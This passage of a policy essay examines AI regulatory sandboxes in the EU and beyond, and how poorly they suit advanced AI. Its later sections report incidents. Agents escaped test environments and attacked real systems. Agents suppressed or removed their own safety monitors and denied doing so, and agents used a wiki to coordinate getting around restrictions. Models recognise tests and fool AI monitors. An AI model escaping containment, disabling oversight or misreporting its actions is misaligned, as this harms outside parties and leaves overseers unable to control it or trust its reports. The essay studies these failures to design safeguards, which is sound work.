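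By contrast, IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), an overview by an association of privacy professionals, states that many member states had already set up sandboxes. The two counts may cover different things. Data-protection authorities in Denmark, France and Luxembourg have run sandboxes on AI and privacy law, and Malta has had a sandbox for testing technology since 2022. Ahern considers Malta's well placed to become an AI Act sandbox. But a company that received privacy advice in the Danish sandbox has not necessarily learned how to meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

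### Do the common rules solve the problem?

Ahern identifies three problems for the European system. Authorities may lack the capacity to run a good sandbox, they may fail to coordinate, and companies may not find the sandboxes attractive enough to join. She wrote before the Commission adopted the common rules, so her assessment may need updating.

Capacity is the least addressed problem. A sandbox authority needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and it has to work with regulators for privacy, equality, consumer protection and competition. The regulation encourages authorities to use existing test facilities, but it can't supply the staff. If each of the 27 EU countries took four projects a year, as Norway's data-protection authority does, the EU would handle 108 a year.

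Sharing a sandbox is the most promising option for small countries. Three countries could each hire one specialist, in medical devices, employment or cybersecurity, instead of each hiring all three. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, recommend joint sandboxes partly for this reason. They add that companies and standards bodies would deal with fewer schemes than the nearly 30 that might otherwise exist.

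The participating countries then have to share the places. Longo and colleagues suggest either fixing each country's share in advance or dividing places in proportion to applications. Suppose Austria, Croatia and Slovenia share 12 places and receive 40, 10 and 10 applications. Equal shares would give each country four places, so 40% of Slovenian applicants would get in but only 10% of Austrian ones. Proportional shares would give Austria eight places and the others two each. That treats applicants more equally, but Slovenia's government might object to paying a third of the cost. Either method could also exclude a project that would have taught the authorities more than the ones they admitted.

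Joint sandboxes bring other practical problems, such as distance and language. Longo and colleagues want participants to receive the same support wherever they are based, with documents in English and each country's own languages. A laboratory in Vienna is less useful to a company in Split than to a local one, so they suggest compensating distant participants with more computing power or online access. The EU's test facilities for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities could also host temporary joint calls for one sector. These would commit governments to much less than a permanent shared sandbox, so they may be easier to start with.

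The November regulation encourages countries to set up joint sandboxes and suggests using a memorandum of understanding. In 2025, Ahern found no sign that any country was planning a joint sandbox. The later deadline gives governments time to consider the idea, though negotiating with a neighbour could take longer than opening a modest sandbox at home.

The common rules do more for coordination because they apply to every sandbox under the Act, so a company should face the same criteria and similar forms in each country. But authorities could still reach different conclusions. AKOS could require software to show recruiters the reasons for a ranking while Austria's authority accepts a simple override button, and both could record their conclusions on the same template. The recitals give authorities the Board's guidance to follow but don't name anyone to settle such a disagreement.

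Harmonised standards would narrow these differences, but most are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality. Until the rest appear, each authority has to set its own pass marks or use someone else's. The Board could help by keeping a shared list of the legal questions that sandboxes have answered. If AKOS and Austria's authority gave different answers, the Board would see the conflict before a company had to satisfy both.

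Making sandboxes attractive to participants is harder because the main drawbacks are in the Act itself. Ahern mentions that participants get no relaxation of the rules and no presumption of conformity, and have to show confidential information to a regulator that may also be dealing with their competitors. Spain tried to reassure applicants by promising permanent confidentiality. That promise would be harder to keep in a joint sandbox, where officials in several countries would see the same confidential information.

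Companies also have alternatives to sandboxes. Small ones can ask the EU's AI Act Service Desk, and larger ones can test on their own, pay a private testing company or rely on their lawyers. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence from advisers that well-resourced companies may prefer to go straight to a conformity assessment. The common rules can at least make applying simpler and cheaper, and mutual recognition makes the result more useful.

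### What recognition means in the EU

Article 58 of the Act requires the Commission's rules to ensure that taking part in a sandbox "carries the same legal effects across the Union", and mutual recognition of results is one of the November regulation's aims. A Portuguese market surveillance authority therefore has to treat an exit report from AKOS as it would one from a Portuguese sandbox.

The report isn't an approval even in Slovenia, so mutual recognition gives it the same limited effect in 26 more countries.

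Stronger recognition would be safe only if authorities trusted each other's work. They could build that trust by retesting a few of each other's cases. Portugal's experts might rerun AKOS's test on the same 500 applications, and AKOS might do the same for a Portuguese project. If nearly all the results matched, the authorities would have good reason to stop repeating each other's tests. More frequent disagreement would reveal a problem that a common template could have hidden.

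### Would companies choose the easiest sandbox?

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing the jurisdiction or sandbox with the easiest terms. Ahern, Marcelin, and Longo and colleagues all warn that it could happen among AI sandboxes. The common rules let any provider covered by the Act apply if it meets the conditions, so a company does not seem to have to use the sandbox in its own country. An authority that has few experts or wants a reputation for being friendly to technology may ask easier questions. Companies that expect trouble elsewhere would then apply to that authority, and others might relax their own standards to compete.

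Differences in what sandboxes offer could have the same effect. Ahern quotes plans for Luxembourg's sandbox to provide "an assurance of compliance" and leave certification to notified bodies. If Slovenia offered only a list of completed tests, many companies would prefer Luxembourg's document, even if Luxembourg's tests were no better. The new regulation should limit such differences, since no sandbox can grant approval.

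But companies benefit from arbitrage only if the lenient sandbox offers something valuable. A company that chose a lenient authority under the AI Act would get a favourable interpretation, perhaps a faster report, and some protection from fines during the project. Inspectors in every country could still examine its product afterwards. Ahern's worry that companies will find the sandboxes unattractive therefore weakens her worry about arbitrage, because benefits too small to attract companies would also give them little reason to seek out the most lenient authority.

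The two concerns could become harder to reconcile if lawmakers made sandboxes more attractive. A presumption of conformity that held across the EU would let companies avoid stricter sandboxes by using the most lenient one. Waivers also give companies a reason to seek out lenient sandboxes. The member states' December recommendation covers sandboxes that can grant temporary exemptions, and its principles aren't binding, so arbitrage may be a bigger problem in those sandboxes than under the AI Act.

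A company can have good reasons to choose a foreign sandbox. It might go to Spain because AESIA has experience, or to a country where it can deal with one office instead of six. Ahern accepts that this kind of competition between authorities may be healthy. To distinguish these companies from those looking for a lenient authority, authorities could ask every applicant whether another sandbox had rejected it, and later compare how often inspectors found serious faults in products from each sandbox. A high rate would be a reason to look at an authority's tests, though it wouldn't prove leniency, since the authority might have taken harder cases.

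### The precedent in finance

Financial regulators tried to connect their sandboxes before AI regulators did. The FCA proposed a "global sandbox" in 2018, and in 2019 it and other regulators launched the Global Financial Innovation Network. The network let firms apply for trials in several countries at once. Each regulator still decided whether to take part in a trial and under what conditions, so a firm had to satisfy every regulator involved.

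Requiring a firm to get into every participating country's sandbox is a demanding condition. The FCA accepted about a third of applicants in its early rounds. If three regulators each accepted a third and decided independently, only one applicant in 27 would get into all three sandboxes. The actual share would probably be higher, because a strong proposal is likely to impress more than one regulator. But the firm also has to meet three sets of customer safeguards, and a joint trial can't start until the slowest regulator is ready.

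Ahern finds little positive precedent for financial sandboxes that cover several countries, and Longo and colleagues find few working examples of joint sandboxes of any kind, especially for AI. The EU didn't create a common framework for financial sandboxes, although about 70% of its member states had such a sandbox by 2024.

European AI authorities have an important advantage over the financial network because they interpret the same Act. AKOS and its Austrian counterpart can often settle a disagreement by agreeing on what a sentence in the Act means. A payments firm testing in London and Singapore faces two different bodies of law, and neither regulator can change the other's. National rules within Europe still differ in areas such as employment law and medical practice. A joint trial of recruitment software is more realistic than one of a chatbot that prescribes medicine, because each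 country has its own rules on who may prescribe.

### International in name or in substance

A good test of whether a sandbox's results are useful abroad is whether an authority in a second country has agreed to do anything differently because of the trial. EU sandboxes modestly meet this test because every member state has to give some weight to an exit report. Sandboxes elsewhere often advertise for foreign companies, but that alone does not make their results useful in other countries.

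Dubai's new AI Sandbox is open to local and international companies. According to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Dubai Future Foundation Launches AI Sandbox*, participants can test in real conditions, get advice on the rules and, in some cases, ask the relevant authorities for exemptions. Applications close on 18 December 2026. A product must exist in at least a basic working form, be ready for commercial use and be able to produce evidence that could inform policy. The sandbox covers fields including health care, education, transport and government services.

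The Dubai scheme is open to international participants and could be valuable to a foreign company that wants to do business there. But an exemption in Dubai does not change the law in Saudi Arabia or Germany, and the announcement mentions no foreign regulator that will recognise the results. Brazil's data-protection authority has a pilot AI sandbox that is more clearly national, because it is built around Brazilian privacy law.

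In 2025, Singapore's media and technology regulator opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the regulator had set up. The sandbox brings companies that use generative AI together with firms that specialise in testing it. It aims to find out how to test real applications rather than to suspend rules, so it is closer to a testbed than to a regulatory sandbox.

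For a company that works in many countries, a test that other regulators can repeat may be more useful than a waiver, which applies only in the country that grants it. If a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong information in 12 of 1,000 test conversations in Singapore, a regulator in Warsaw can run the same conversations in Polish and compare the results. The regulator needs the questions, the scoring rules and the exact version of the software, but doesn't need a treaty with Singapore. Regulators who can't yet agree on who should approve a product could start by publishing those three things.

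## Where advanced AI does not fit the sandbox

Sandboxes depend on several assumptions. One is that a system behaves in much the same way whenever someone tests it; otherwise, a regulator in Warsaw could not learn from a chatbot test in Singapore. Most of these assumptions hold for the Ljubljana company's recruitment software, but they often fail for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents that run on them.

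| Assumption | What it lets the regulator do |
|---|---|
| The product has a defined use | Choose relevant tests and set pass marks |
| The trial has firm limits | Cap the number of people a fault can reach |
| The product stays the same afterwards | Apply the results to what the company later sells |
| Any harm is small and reversible | Allow mistakes and make the company put them right |
| The regulator can judge the results | Decide when to relax the safeguards and when to stop |
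| The firm needs the regulator's help | Attract volunteers who will also share bad news |

### One use and one version

AKOS can test recruitment software on 500 old applications because it knows what the software is for. A general-purpose model might both rank job applicants and rewrite a bank's payment system, and a good result on the first task is weak evidence about the second. Spain's sandbox avoided this problem by examining Airbus's assistant for a single purpose, but it did not examine the other uses of Gemini, the model the assistant runs on.

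Even a single use of an agent is hard to define. An agent filling a vacancy might search the web, write to candidates and book interviews, so the sandbox plan has to list permitted actions as well as a purpose. A precise list helps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra went beyond its task and completed an attack on simulated outsiders in 29.2% of runs. The rate fell substantially when the instructions prohibited anything not on the list. But Astra had often gone beyond its task even when its written reasoning identified the limits, so a list can't be the only safeguard.

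The product also changes quickly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November. A six-month test that began with the first version would have ended after the third came out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

Small differences in training can matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in accepting that some tasks are impossible. Its tests at the time showed only a slight difference in behaviour, and it released the version without the extra training because employees found that version more usable. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this was a mistake that probably made the model more willing to break rules.

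Repeated entry would solve part of the problem. The sandbox plan could stay open for as long as the company sells the product, and every new version would have to pass the agreed tests before replacing the old one. OpenAI did something similar with an internal model that had misbehaved. According to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, it tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had gone wrong, then restored limited access. The new safeguards caught significantly more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated the remaining failures as low severity.

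Retesting for old failures can't reveal new ones, so each round would also need some new tests. Each round would have to be quick, too. An EU authority has three months to answer an application, so if it treated every version of a model as a new application, it might approve one that the company had already withdrawn.

### Agents that left the test environment

The FCA can limit the damage from a payments trial by capping the number of customers. For an AI agent, the most important limit is often a software sandbox that keeps it away from outside systems, and several of these software sandboxes failed in 2026.

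Anthropic's assessment covers four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional organisation's network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The site removed it in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it.

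In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Some of OpenAI's agents also tampered with the company's systems and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

Had a regulator supervised one of Anthropic's tests, the sandbox plan might have stated that the agent would have no contact with outside systems. The statement would have been false from the first day, and neither side would have known. A duty to report serious incidents would not have helped quickly either. One of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. (A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found no other case as serious.)

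The people affected had no connection to the tests. In a normal sandbox trial, the regulator knows roughly who might be harmed, can ask for their consent and can check that the company can compensate them. Here, anyone with a computer on the internet could have been harmed. The company would still have been liable, but the authority could not have judged in advance how much insurance was enough. Deleted records may also be impossible to restore, even if the company pays compensation.

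These tests were unusual because the models were told to carry out a cyberattack and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it ships with its products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, which is probably right for an agent that books interviews. But a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to run tests like these, so the incidents are still relevant to oversight.

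Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but not the one that AISI reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. Once the model had that access, the only barrier to such actions was its own adherence to its task.

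A sandbox plan can address both kinds of failure. Before each run, someone independent of the company could try to reach a harmless outside server from inside the test environment, and the run would go ahead only if the attempt failed. The plan could also require the run to stop automatically if the agent later got past the barrier. Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a run when a model probes the barrier or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents.

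For an agent that needs outside access to do its job, staged access is a better safeguard than a cap on customers. The agent might first only read information, then propose actions for a person to approve, and later act alone where somebody can still undo the result. For example, a payment agent could schedule transfers with a 24-hour delay before the money leaves the account. Staged access keeps most mistakes reversible, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending a message that contains someone's medical records.

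### Models that recognise a test

A trial that finds no problems is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. However, advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.89, a model shown one test record and one real record will rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families studied, the newest model scored highest. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, and doesn't show whether they act on it.

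*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

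The models seem to have been guessing what the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

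Other models behave better when they detect or are told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single test environment, so the contrast between the two versions matters more than the exact figures. The FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with suspicious or fake content, the model misbehaved more and less often mentioned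 being tested.

The rule of three then stops working, because it limits the rate of harm only in cases like those in the trial. Suppose that a model never does harm when it believes it is in a test, and does harm at a rate *h* when it doesn't. It recognises a share *r* of test cases, and mistakes a share *s* of real cases for tests. Its rate of harm is then (1 − *r*)*h* in the trial and (1 − *s*)*h* in real use. After *n* cases without harm, the upper bound for the trial is 3/*n*, so the upper bound for real use is:

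3/*n* × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*)

Infobae reports that the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real ones. If a model recognises 80% of tests (*r*) and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests (*s*), the bound after 500 clean cases rises from 0.6% to 2.7%. If *r* is 99% and *s* is still 10%, it rises to 54%. If the model recognises every test, a clean trial sets no bound, however long it lasts.

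A regulator can't correct for this because nobody knows *r*, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The formula also assumes that recognition always makes a model behave better, which isn't a safe assumption. When Anthropic rebuilt the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, in every run where a model did severe harm, it had concluded that something about the situation was fake. A trial could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

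Mythos 5 shows how misleading a good test result can be. In June, Anthropic announced that its automated assessment had found little misaligned behaviour in the model, similar to the level in Claude Opus 4.8. But in the simulation that Anthropic built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

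A gap in testing, rather than the model recognizing that it was being tested, may have misled the June assessment. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Any product trial can miss the situation in which the product fails, but the problem is worse for a general-purpose model because there are so many situations to test. According to the documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

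Tests still have some value. According to OpenAI, models that scored better in its test also tended to behave better in real use, so the test could help rank them even though its estimates of how often they would fail were inaccurate. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a safety result also report how easily models detect that they are being tested. A sandbox authority could easily require this.

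A trial with real users has an advantage here because it doesn't have to imitate real use. Doctronic's patients, for example, actually need their tablets. But a regulator can't use real people to test whether an agent would attack a hospital, so it needs a convincing imitation. OpenAI has tried continuing real conversations, with identifying details removed, while another model simulates the replies from outside software. It found that inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal that the conversation is a test. Isolating an agent for safety therefore makes a test less realistic, because the isolation also gives the agent clues that it is being tested.

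### Judging the evidence

A regulator may struggle to interpret even good data. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the company's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. In July, Anthropic thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In reruns with clearer evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still kept going, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

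Outside experts can do this work, but they need time and access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. METR has agreed on a longer investigation of Anthropic's incidents, with an initial period of eight weeks. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. An agency like AKOS could perhaps pay for one such investigation, but probably not for one per version.

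Expert evaluators sometimes can't reach a conclusion about a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one advanced model because the model so often referred to being tested. A sandbox authority also needs to be free to report that it can't reach a conclusion. If its exit report allows only "passed" or "failed", officials will feel pressure to choose one.

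Using AI to read the records would save time, but the AI can also be misled. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning had led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An authority that relies on such a monitor should run it with and without the reasoning and have a person review cases where the results differ.

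### Systems that change their own safeguards

In AI policy, "self-regulation" usually means that companies police themselves. President Trump has urged the AI industry to do this, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The weakness of this approach is that outsiders depend on what a company chooses to reveal. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes how two outside researchers found 15,000 edits on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board for getting around restrictions. OpenAI had known about the May incident but had not disclosed it.

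A self-regulating AI system monitors or changes its own behaviour or safeguards while it operates. This can be useful. In a simple case, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline declines to answer a doctor when it has too little information. Self-regulation becomes dangerous when a system can also loosen its safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed two such cases on 20 October 2026. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from staff feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there during the search. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent eventually treated this instruction as covering automatic safety alerts too, and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received a warning. In the second case, an agent was moving a program to match existing code. It removed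 the program's monitor and a test that checked monitoring was in place. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent answered no.

According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows an instruction too zealously, but it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI is also testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for excuses to do so. Clearer instructions might correct overzealousness, but they wouldn't stop an agent that looks for excuses, because it will find them in clear instructions too.

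A fixed sandbox plan is poorly suited to either kind. The plan lists the safeguards in place when the parties sign it, and under the Commission's 2025 draft they could change it only by agreement. An agent could remove one of those safeguards within hours, without either party's consent. If it disabled a monitor but reported that the monitor was still running, the company might repeat this to the authority in good faith. It is unclear whether the company would still count as having followed the plan and so keep its protection from fines.

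The plan can't list every change in advance, but it can set rules for changes. One rule could let the agent tighten a safeguard by itself but require a person's approval to loosen it. That approval should name the safeguard and go directly from the person to the control system, since both of OpenAI's agents had treated ordinary instructions as permission. Another rule could keep the safeguards under a separate account that the agent can't alter.

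The authority could also check that the monitor's alerts still get through. The monitor could send AKOS a harmless test alert every hour, and the trial could pause whenever one failed to arrive. In OpenAI's first case, this would have revealed within about an hour that alerts were being suppressed. Checking only that the monitor was running would have missed the problem, because the monitor kept running while its alerts were suppressed.

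These rules also have to cover any other work the agent starts. OpenAI found several cases in which a monitored agent launched other work that was not monitored. It now plans to require a written argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that does not meet this requirement. A sandbox authority could ask for the same kind of document before a trial.

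Continuous monitoring is the main alternative to relying on a plan. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. The first layer checks the model's internal activity for warning signs. Next come an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these find. Continuous monitoring suits a changing system much better than an exit report six months later. But the company that builds the monitors also decides what counts as a problem, so a regulator would need to plant some known failures and check whether the monitors detect them.

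### Models that never reach the market

A sandbox is meant to help a product reach the market, but an advanced model can do a lot before then. OpenAI's two October cases happened during internal engineering work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a "highly capable, internal-only research model" was responsible for much of the activity, which a regulator that waited for a product launch would have missed.

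Companies may keep their strongest models to themselves for longer. *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026) relays an Axios report that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep unreleased frontier models inside the company, and that some propose a pause in training. Keeping a model from the public prevents some misuse, but it also means there is no product to test in a sandbox.

Internal use can itself have large effects, because it speeds up the building of the next model. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites METR's estimate that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times. At 1.9 times, a year's work takes a little over six months, so authorities have less time to examine one model before the next arrives. METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so a trial of the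 released model would have understated what the company could already do.

The EU's sandboxes could in principle take a system at this stage, since they accept projects still in development. But entry is voluntary, and the AI Act exempts much research before market launch, though lawyers dispute how far that exemption reaches. Companies publish some information themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on the models' internal deployment. However, a system card appears when a model is released, which is too late to influence earlier internal use.

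It would be better to start supervision when a company first gives a model broad access to the company's own systems. Staged access could then work much as it does in Utah. The model might start with isolated tasks, move on to writing code that an engineer approves, and gain more freedom only after outside experts had examined the records. This would require the authority to know that the model exists.

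### Why a large developer might stay away

AKOS would advise the Ljubljana company for free, but such advice is worth much less to a developer of advanced AI, which has its own lawyers and testing staff and may have to pay a fee. Companies as well known as OpenAI and Anthropic also don't need a regulator's acceptance to attract investors. The Act's sandboxes are for AI systems, so it is unclear how much protection from fines a developer would get for the underlying model.

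The developer, meanwhile, would have to show officials its most valuable secrets and risk giving them evidence of misbehaviour that they could act on. A company that has kept an incident quiet for months has little reason to volunteer.

A few companies staying out of the sandbox would matter more for advanced AI than for recruitment software. If 95% of recruitment companies stayed out, AKOS could still learn from the other 5% which rules were confusing. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If there were five and two stayed out, the regulator would learn nothing about those two from its sandbox, and they might be the ones with the most to hide.

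Large developers sometimes want what a regulator can offer. A developer that wanted its own agent to renew prescriptions in Utah would need a waiver, as Doctronic did, and big banks joined the FCA's live testing even though they could afford any adviser. But these incentives bring only one use of a model into a sandbox at a time. A developer could complete a prescribing trial with an excellent record while using a stronger model, which no regulator had seen, on its internal systems.

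OpenAI and Anthropic have also given METR's investigators access without a sandbox. Both did so after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, when they needed someone independent to examine what had happened. A regulator that hopes to prevent another incident needs similar access beforehand, when the company has much less to gain from granting it.

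## Who could run a sandbox for the most capable AI

A public body would need a law compelling companies to grant the kind of access METR had, or something to offer them in return, to get that access before an incident. The EU's AI Office has legal powers and may also set up a sandbox. The British and American governments' testing institutes cannot compel companies or relax rules for them, but companies have shown the institutes new models before release.

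### The AI Office's own sandbox

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to let the AI Office run a sandbox for the whole EU (Article 57(3a)). The Office would take the place of a national authority and, like AKOS, could not waive any rules.

The sandbox would accept only the AI systems that Article 75(1) puts under the Office's supervision. That article covers a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group of companies developed both. ChatGPT qualifies because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. The article also covers any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model.

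AKOS would still supervise the Ljubljana company, because the company builds on somebody else's model. If OpenAI made its own recruitment software, the AI Office would supervise it. If OpenAI then wanted to test the software with a recruitment agency in Vienna, the Office would have to work with another authority, because it supervises a system's users only when they belong to the same group as the provider.

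National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when one company developed both the system and its underlying model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A developer that wanted to test its agent in a power grid's control room would therefore have to use a national sandbox. National regulators know more about power grids, but if the trial exposed a fault in the underlying model, they would have no power over the model.

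Article 75(1) lists only AI systems, not models, which the Commission supervises under a separate part of the Act. A sandbox trial of ChatGPT would therefore examine its model in only that product, as Spain's sandbox examined Gemini only in the Airbus assistant. An internal coding agent is also a system, but sandboxes are meant for systems that are not yet in service, so an agent that already writes much of its company's code doesn't fit.

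It is also unclear when the sandbox will open. The Commission's 2025 proposal, in a Council of the EU document, was for the Office to set it up from 2028, and the law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave companies the same date. Under the adopted paragraph, which has no date, the Office "may" establish a sandbox, so it could open one before 2028 or not at all.

Supporters can point out that a company would deal with one office that knows both the model and the product, instead of 27 that know neither well. CMS suggests that companies could also use sandboxes to influence guidance and later standards. This could greatly help a start-up that trains its own model. Large developers, which build the models that worry governments most, would gain much less.

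The Office would also have to keep several roles separate. Under the amended Article 75, it is responsible for the conformity assessments of high-risk systems in its remit that need an outside assessor, although notified bodies would carry them out. It could therefore advise a company in the sandbox, oversee the assessment of the same product and later investigate it. Separate teams would help, but the Office is small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them working on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

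If five developers each produced six new versions a year, 38 safety staff could spend about 15 person-months on each version. That would be enough for serious testing if the staff did nothing else, but they also have to help supervise every other general-purpose model on the EU market.

### Powers that don't need volunteers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft procedural rules that would also let it access the model's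 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that run the model.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can tell a model provider to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these instructions "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

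| | EU-level sandbox | Powers over models |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Systems under Article 75(1) | General-purpose models |
| How it starts | The company applies | The Commission decides |
| What the company gets | Advice and some protection from fines | No advice or protection |
| What officials see | Whatever the sandbox plan provides for | The model, including source code |
| Available since | Not yet open | 2 August 2026 |

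These powers solve the problem of companies that decline to take part. They are less useful for following a model over time, because an evaluation is an inspection and doesn't include a plan for loosening restrictions on the model in stages.

The closest thing to such a plan is a binding commitment. When the Commission discusses a systemic risk with a model's provider, the provider can offer to take certain measures, and the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The 2026 amendments created a similar procedure for systems under Article 75(1). If a company breaks its commitments under that procedure, the Office can reopen the case and charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it complies.

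Suppose a developer under investigation promised to have an outsider check its test environment before every cybersecurity exercise, and to send the Office its monitoring records each month. These commitments would look much like a sandbox plan, except that breaking them would be expensive. Relying on such commitments seems a more realistic way to supervise a large developer than waiting for it to apply to a sandbox. But a developer has little reason to offer them until it is under investigation.

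Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, wants regulators to clarify in advance which measures they could require. He suggests these might include restricting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Such a restriction would in effect be an order to keep the model in a software sandbox.

The Office can't investigate a problem it doesn't know about. The Act already requires companies to report some serious incidents, but Soares relays that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Employees may be a better source. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel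 through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations. An engineer could use it to tell the Office about a powerful internal model years before the company sold it, or even if the company never sold it.

Legal power over a foreign company may also be hard to use. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad, as La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The same official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, since Europe depends on their technology, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

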